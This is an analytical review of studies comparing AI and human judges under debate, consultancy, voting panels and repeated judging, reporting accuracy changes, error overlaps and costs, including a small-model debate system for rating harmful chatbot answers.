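| Claude Sonnet 4 | 190 | 162 | 150 | 5 | 17 |

For human judges, McNemar's test gives p = 0.003, or 0.028 after correction for the study's other comparisons. The corrected values are 0.044 for GPT-5.2's gain and 0.068 for Claude Sonnet 4's loss. The paper's title is a little too broad because one of the AI judges, GPT-5.2, improved, though it may not be much weaker than the debaters. The AI judges also answered each question twice, with the arguments in opposite orders, so their judgements are not all independent.

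People might have improved only because they had a second try. To check this, Carro and colleagues had 80 other people question a single model that argued for one assigned answer, right or wrong. With this setup, called consultancy, 16 wrong judgements became right and 18 right ones became wrong. Average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 in the debates. A team that chose between the two methods by asking judges how sure they felt would have preferred consultancy.

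#### How good the judge was to begin with

Debate turned about 10.5% of right answers into wrong ones for both people (4 of 38) and Claude Sonnet 4 (17 of 162), a similarity that is hard to see in the table. It corrected 35% of people's wrong answers and 18% of Claude's, but the larger difference is that Claude had only 28 wrong answers to correct.

If *a* is the judge's accuracy before the debate, *c* the share of wrong answers that debate corrects and *s* the share of right answers that it spoils, then debate helps when

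(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *s*, or *a* < *c* / (*c* + *s*)

If debate affected a judge at the same rates as it affected people, a judge who started above 77% accuracy would become less accurate. Claude started at 85%. The rates come from small counts and would change with the difficulty of the questions, but a team can estimate them from a pilot and skip debate where the judge is already good. GPT-5.2 started at a similar accuracy to Claude but still improved, because debate turned only 2 of its 168 right answers wrong.

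A second experiment gave the AI judges more errors to correct. Carro and colleagues instructed them to hold a general belief about the topic, which was true in half the cases and false in the other half. Claude Sonnet 4 started at 52% accuracy, yet debate corrected only 25 of its wrong judgements and made 31 correct ones wrong, so a lack of room to improve can't be the whole explanation. But the instructions told the judge to answer from its assigned perspective and also to revise that perspective for good reasons, so some of these errors may reflect following instructions more than belief.

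Small open models had a more basic problem, in that the order of the arguments affected their judgments. Gemma 3 4B, with no assigned belief, fell from 72% accuracy to 48% after the debates. It was right 68% of the time when the argument for the correct statement came first and 27% when it came second.

### Panels that vote

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) compared panels with single judges on a much larger scale. Sixteen small models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, each gave 64,824 verdicts on whether another model had answered a question correctly. The judges saw a reference answer, which makes the task easier than most safety judgements.

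The best single judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. Laddha and colleagues formed all ten possible panels of three from the five best judges, and the best panel was right 89.61% of the time. That is about 39 more correct verdicts out of 64,824, and the panel needed three times as many model runs. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.12 points, and picking the best of ten panels on the test data slightly favours the panel, so there is no evidence of a real gain.

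If the judges had made independent errors, such a panel would have been wrong on only about 3% of cases. The actual panel was wrong on 10.4%, so the judges' errors must overlap heavily.

Debate did worse, and every debate scored lower than its strongest member did alone. Three agents gave verdicts, criticised one another and revised for up to five rounds, with a majority vote if they still disagreed. Three copies of Qwen3-4B scored 87.04%, compared with 87.81% for one copy alone, and the best debate between different models scored 3.29 points below its best member. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a bare right-or-wrong verdict gives the agents little to discuss, so a confident mistake can spread to an agent that was right. They report only totals, so readers can't tell how often that happened.

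#### What a vote adds after a debate

Carro and colleagues also tested panels by putting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and taking the majority answer. The majority was right in 43% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after. Most of that rise came from the debate, because individual participants in the experiments that supplied the groups were already right 54% to 63% of the time afterwards. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence gave the right answer in two more groups.

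Group discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. After 127 people read the debate and discussed the question in small groups, 6 changed a wrong answer to a right one and 7 did the opposite, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges were less accurate when they had to reach a consensus. Compared with a majority vote taken before the discussion, the consensus corrected 5 of 386 panel decisions and made 24 correct ones wrong. About 16 panels never agreed, and the researchers counted those as wrong, which could account for as many as 16 of the 24 new errors. A company that sent such cases to a person would see a smaller drop in accuracy.

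Discussion did raise the accuracy of judges in panels of seven drawn from several models, from 58% to 64%. The judges also had different personas, so the mixture of models may not explain the gain. They also had assigned beliefs, half of which were false, so the result can't show whether a panel would beat its best member working normally.

### A win rate that is not an accuracy

*DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) has the most lopsided result against deliberation. Five small models each drafted an answer to each of 270 questions. In the baseline, GPT-4o picked the best draft. Three other methods chose a draft by ranking, by scoring against a rubric, or by a debate in which each draft had a defender. The paper reports a "win rate" of 82.5% for the baseline and 13.8% for debate, the best of the other three.

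These win rates do not measure accuracy. The paper describes comparisons between pairs of answers, but the four rates add up to 100%, apart from rounding, and the raw wins add up to about 270. The rates therefore appear to be each method's share of first places, in which case a method that was nearly always a close second would have a rate near zero.

GPT-4o picked the baseline's answers and also awarded the first places, so it was in effect judging its own choices. The ranking and rubric methods used the weaker GPT-4o-mini and won 3.2% and 0.6% of first places. Ranking is almost the same procedure as the baseline, since in both a single model reads five drafts and picks one. The gap between the baseline's 82.5% and ranking's 3.2% is probably due more to which model picked the answers than to deliberation.

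Kaushal and Singh had Claude 3.5 Haiku repeat the judging, and it agreed with GPT-4o on 68.4% of verdicts. That makes it less likely that the baseline led only because of the choice of judge, but Haiku had written some of the drafts. The questions came with researched reference answers, so a count of correct answers, with wins and losses for each method, would have been more informative. The difference in token use is clearer, with the debate using 15,884 tokens per question and the baseline 6,400.

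### Asking one judge twice

Before adding more judges, a team can try to improve the one it has. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested ways of doing this on 400 pairs of chatbot answers for which people had chosen the better answer or declared a tie. In the most successful method, the judge reasons step by step and scores the answers on a rubric, then judges the pair again with the answers in the opposite order. If the two verdicts differ, the result is a tie. This takes two calls to the judge instead of one.

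| Judge | Only the new method right | Only the plain prompt right | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69 | 23 | 11.5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47 | 17 | 7.5 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45 | 27 | 4.5 points |
| GPT-4o | 42 | 39 | 0.8 points |

The gains for Claude and Gemini Flash remain significant after a correction for 20 comparisons. Claude also gained 7 points from step-by-step reasoning alone, with 62 wins and 33 losses, but whether that gain remains significant after the correction depends on the statistical test. With GPT-4o, the new method corrected 42 wrong results and made 39 right ones wrong.

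Gemini 2.5 Flash with this method agreed with people on 71.0% of pairs, more than any other judge in the study, at about $0.001 per comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 with the same method reached 69.5% at about $0.015. With a plain prompt, Claude scored 58%, so a team that tested a new panel against that setup would be using a weak and expensive baseline.

The gains did not hold for every kind of case. Soumik also used a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better but the other looks attractive. On that benchmark, judging each pair in both orders and calling it a tie when the two verdicts disagreed lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73% to 62%, because a tie was never the right answer. By contrast, people had declared a tie 24% of the time on the first set of pairs.

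### Panels that search for errors

Panels did much better at finding flaws in long mathematical arguments. In *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), models listed the faulty steps in 200 competition-problem solutions that human experts had marked. Each juror first worked alone. Then either one model merged the lists, or the jurors discussed them under a moderator that could see the discussion but not the problem or the solution.

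The score in the table is the harmonic mean of recall and specificity over individual steps, as a percentage.

| Panel | Best member alone | Panel after discussion | Precision / recall | Panel after merging | Precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five leading models | 83.9 | 84.4 | 77.5 / 87.1 | 83.2 | 78.7 / 82.3 |
| Same, without GPT-5.4 | 73.7 | 81.7 | 78.9 / 78.2 | 81.3 | 78.8 / 78.0 |
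| Five large open models | 69.4 | 80.2 | 79.6 / 75.0 | 78.8 | 81.1 / 71.3 |
| Five smaller open models | 65.4 | 80.8 | 78.3 / 77.4 | 79.3 | 82.9 / 71.3 |

The panel with GPT-5.4 barely beat GPT-5.4 alone, while the two open panels beat their best members by 11 and 15 points. In three of the panels, discussion found more of the real flaws than merging did but also raised more false alarms. In the panel without GPT-5.4, the two methods gave almost the same precision and recall.

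These panels succeeded where Laddha's failed because their jurors searched a long argument for flaws, so one juror could notice a flaw that another overlooked, and the panel could keep both jurors' findings. When jurors each give a single verdict on a whole answer, three similar jurors tend to give the same one. Most of the improvement was in recall, as expected from a rule that acts when any juror raises a flag. Keeping every flaw that any juror reported, without discussion, beat discussion in two of six panels. Majority voting did badly, with a recall of 38% to 63%, because jurors seldom flagged exactly the same step.

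A panel can also work with samples from a single model. Three samples from one open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 82.3 after discussion, 13 points more than the best of the three alone. Checking all 200 solutions this way cost $12.35, while a single pass by Claude Opus 4.6 cost $79.13 and scored 73.7.

A better prompt might have closed some of the gap. Wang and colleagues told each juror to report only criticisms it rated highly specific, which may have lowered the recall of jurors working alone. When they gave GPT-5.4 a simpler prompt from an earlier paper, it scored 85.3 by itself, higher than any of the panels. Its lead over the best panel is within the margin of error, but the result gives no evidence that a team with access to GPT-5.4 needs a panel for this task.

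### A debate between small models

Debate among small models can also be cheaper than a single large judge. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that decides whether an attack made a chatbot give a harmful answer. A critic argues that the answer is unsafe, a defender argues that it is safe, and a third agent decides. All three run on the same small model and discuss the same five aspects of safety, which are chosen for each case.

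On 11,100 human-labelled answers, the debate with Qwen3-14B agreed with the labels at a kappa of 0.733, compared with 0.759 for GPT-4o judging alone. The debate cost 46% as much as GPT-4o. An earlier system with several agents, running on the same small model, reached 0.555. Lin and colleagues also found that debate between small models worked better than prompting one once, and that most of the gain came within a few rounds.

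The comparison with GPT-4o may be slightly unfair to the debate. One person scored each answer first, and two others reviewed it only if the scores from that person, GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model differed by more than two points on a ten-point scale. The reviewers did not see the models' scores. But if both models made the same mistake as the first scorer, it would have stayed in the labels and counted in GPT-4o's favour, much as in discrepant analysis.

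Before replacing GPT-4o, a team would still need to see which harmful answers only one of the two caught, since similar kappas don't show that.

### Equal totals and different answers

*Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law* found that panels solved some legal questions that a single model failed, but failed others that the single model solved, with no overall gain.

Suppose a judge and a panel each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. They might be right on the same 70, in which case the panel is a waste of money. Or both might be right on 60, with another 10 that only the judge gets right and 10 that only the panel gets right. Somebody who always knew which of the two to believe would then get 80. A rule for choosing between them is called a selector. If it picks the right one in a share *q* of the disagreements, the combined accuracy is

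share both get right + *q* × share on which exactly one is right

In the example this is 60% + 20% × *q*, so the selector helps if it is right more than half the time. When wins and losses are unequal, it has to do better than always trusting the mechanism with more wins. For GPT-4o in Soumik's test, it would have to be right in more than 42 of the 81 cases where the answer changed. A perfect selector would raise accuracy from 66% to about 75%, but a real one is unlikely to get close, because some of the 81 changes are surely random variation between runs, which no selector can predict.

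In the experiment with assigned beliefs, debate corrected 32 of GPT-5.2's judgements and spoiled 28. It corrected 26 and spoiled none among judges with a true belief, but corrected 6 and spoiled 28 among those with a false belief. A selector can't use this difference, because its choice must be made before anyone knows the right answer, and therefore whether the judge's belief is true.

Human judges' confidence helped indicate whether they were right. Those who reported a confidence of at least 75 after the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all human judges. But Claude Sonnet 4 judges assigned a false belief were less confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones.

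Choosing the method by type of question can work better, and observing the type takes no extra computation. In tests by Laddha and colleagues, Qwen3-4B was right 87.6% of the time when it had to answer at once and 87.8% when it could reason at length. On WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, long reasoning raised accuracy from 71% to 95%. Since the totals are almost equal, the quick verdicts must have done better on the other questions taken together. A team could use long reasoning for the pronoun puzzles and quick verdicts where they do as well or better. This could improve accuracy and use less computation than reasoning at length on every question.

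A rule like that requires running only one of the two mechanisms on each case. A selector that compares the mechanisms' confidence has to run both on every case, unless the team builds it as a cascade. Either selector is a new mechanism, so the team should test it on fresh disagreements. With enough features to choose from, some rule will always seem to explain the old ones.
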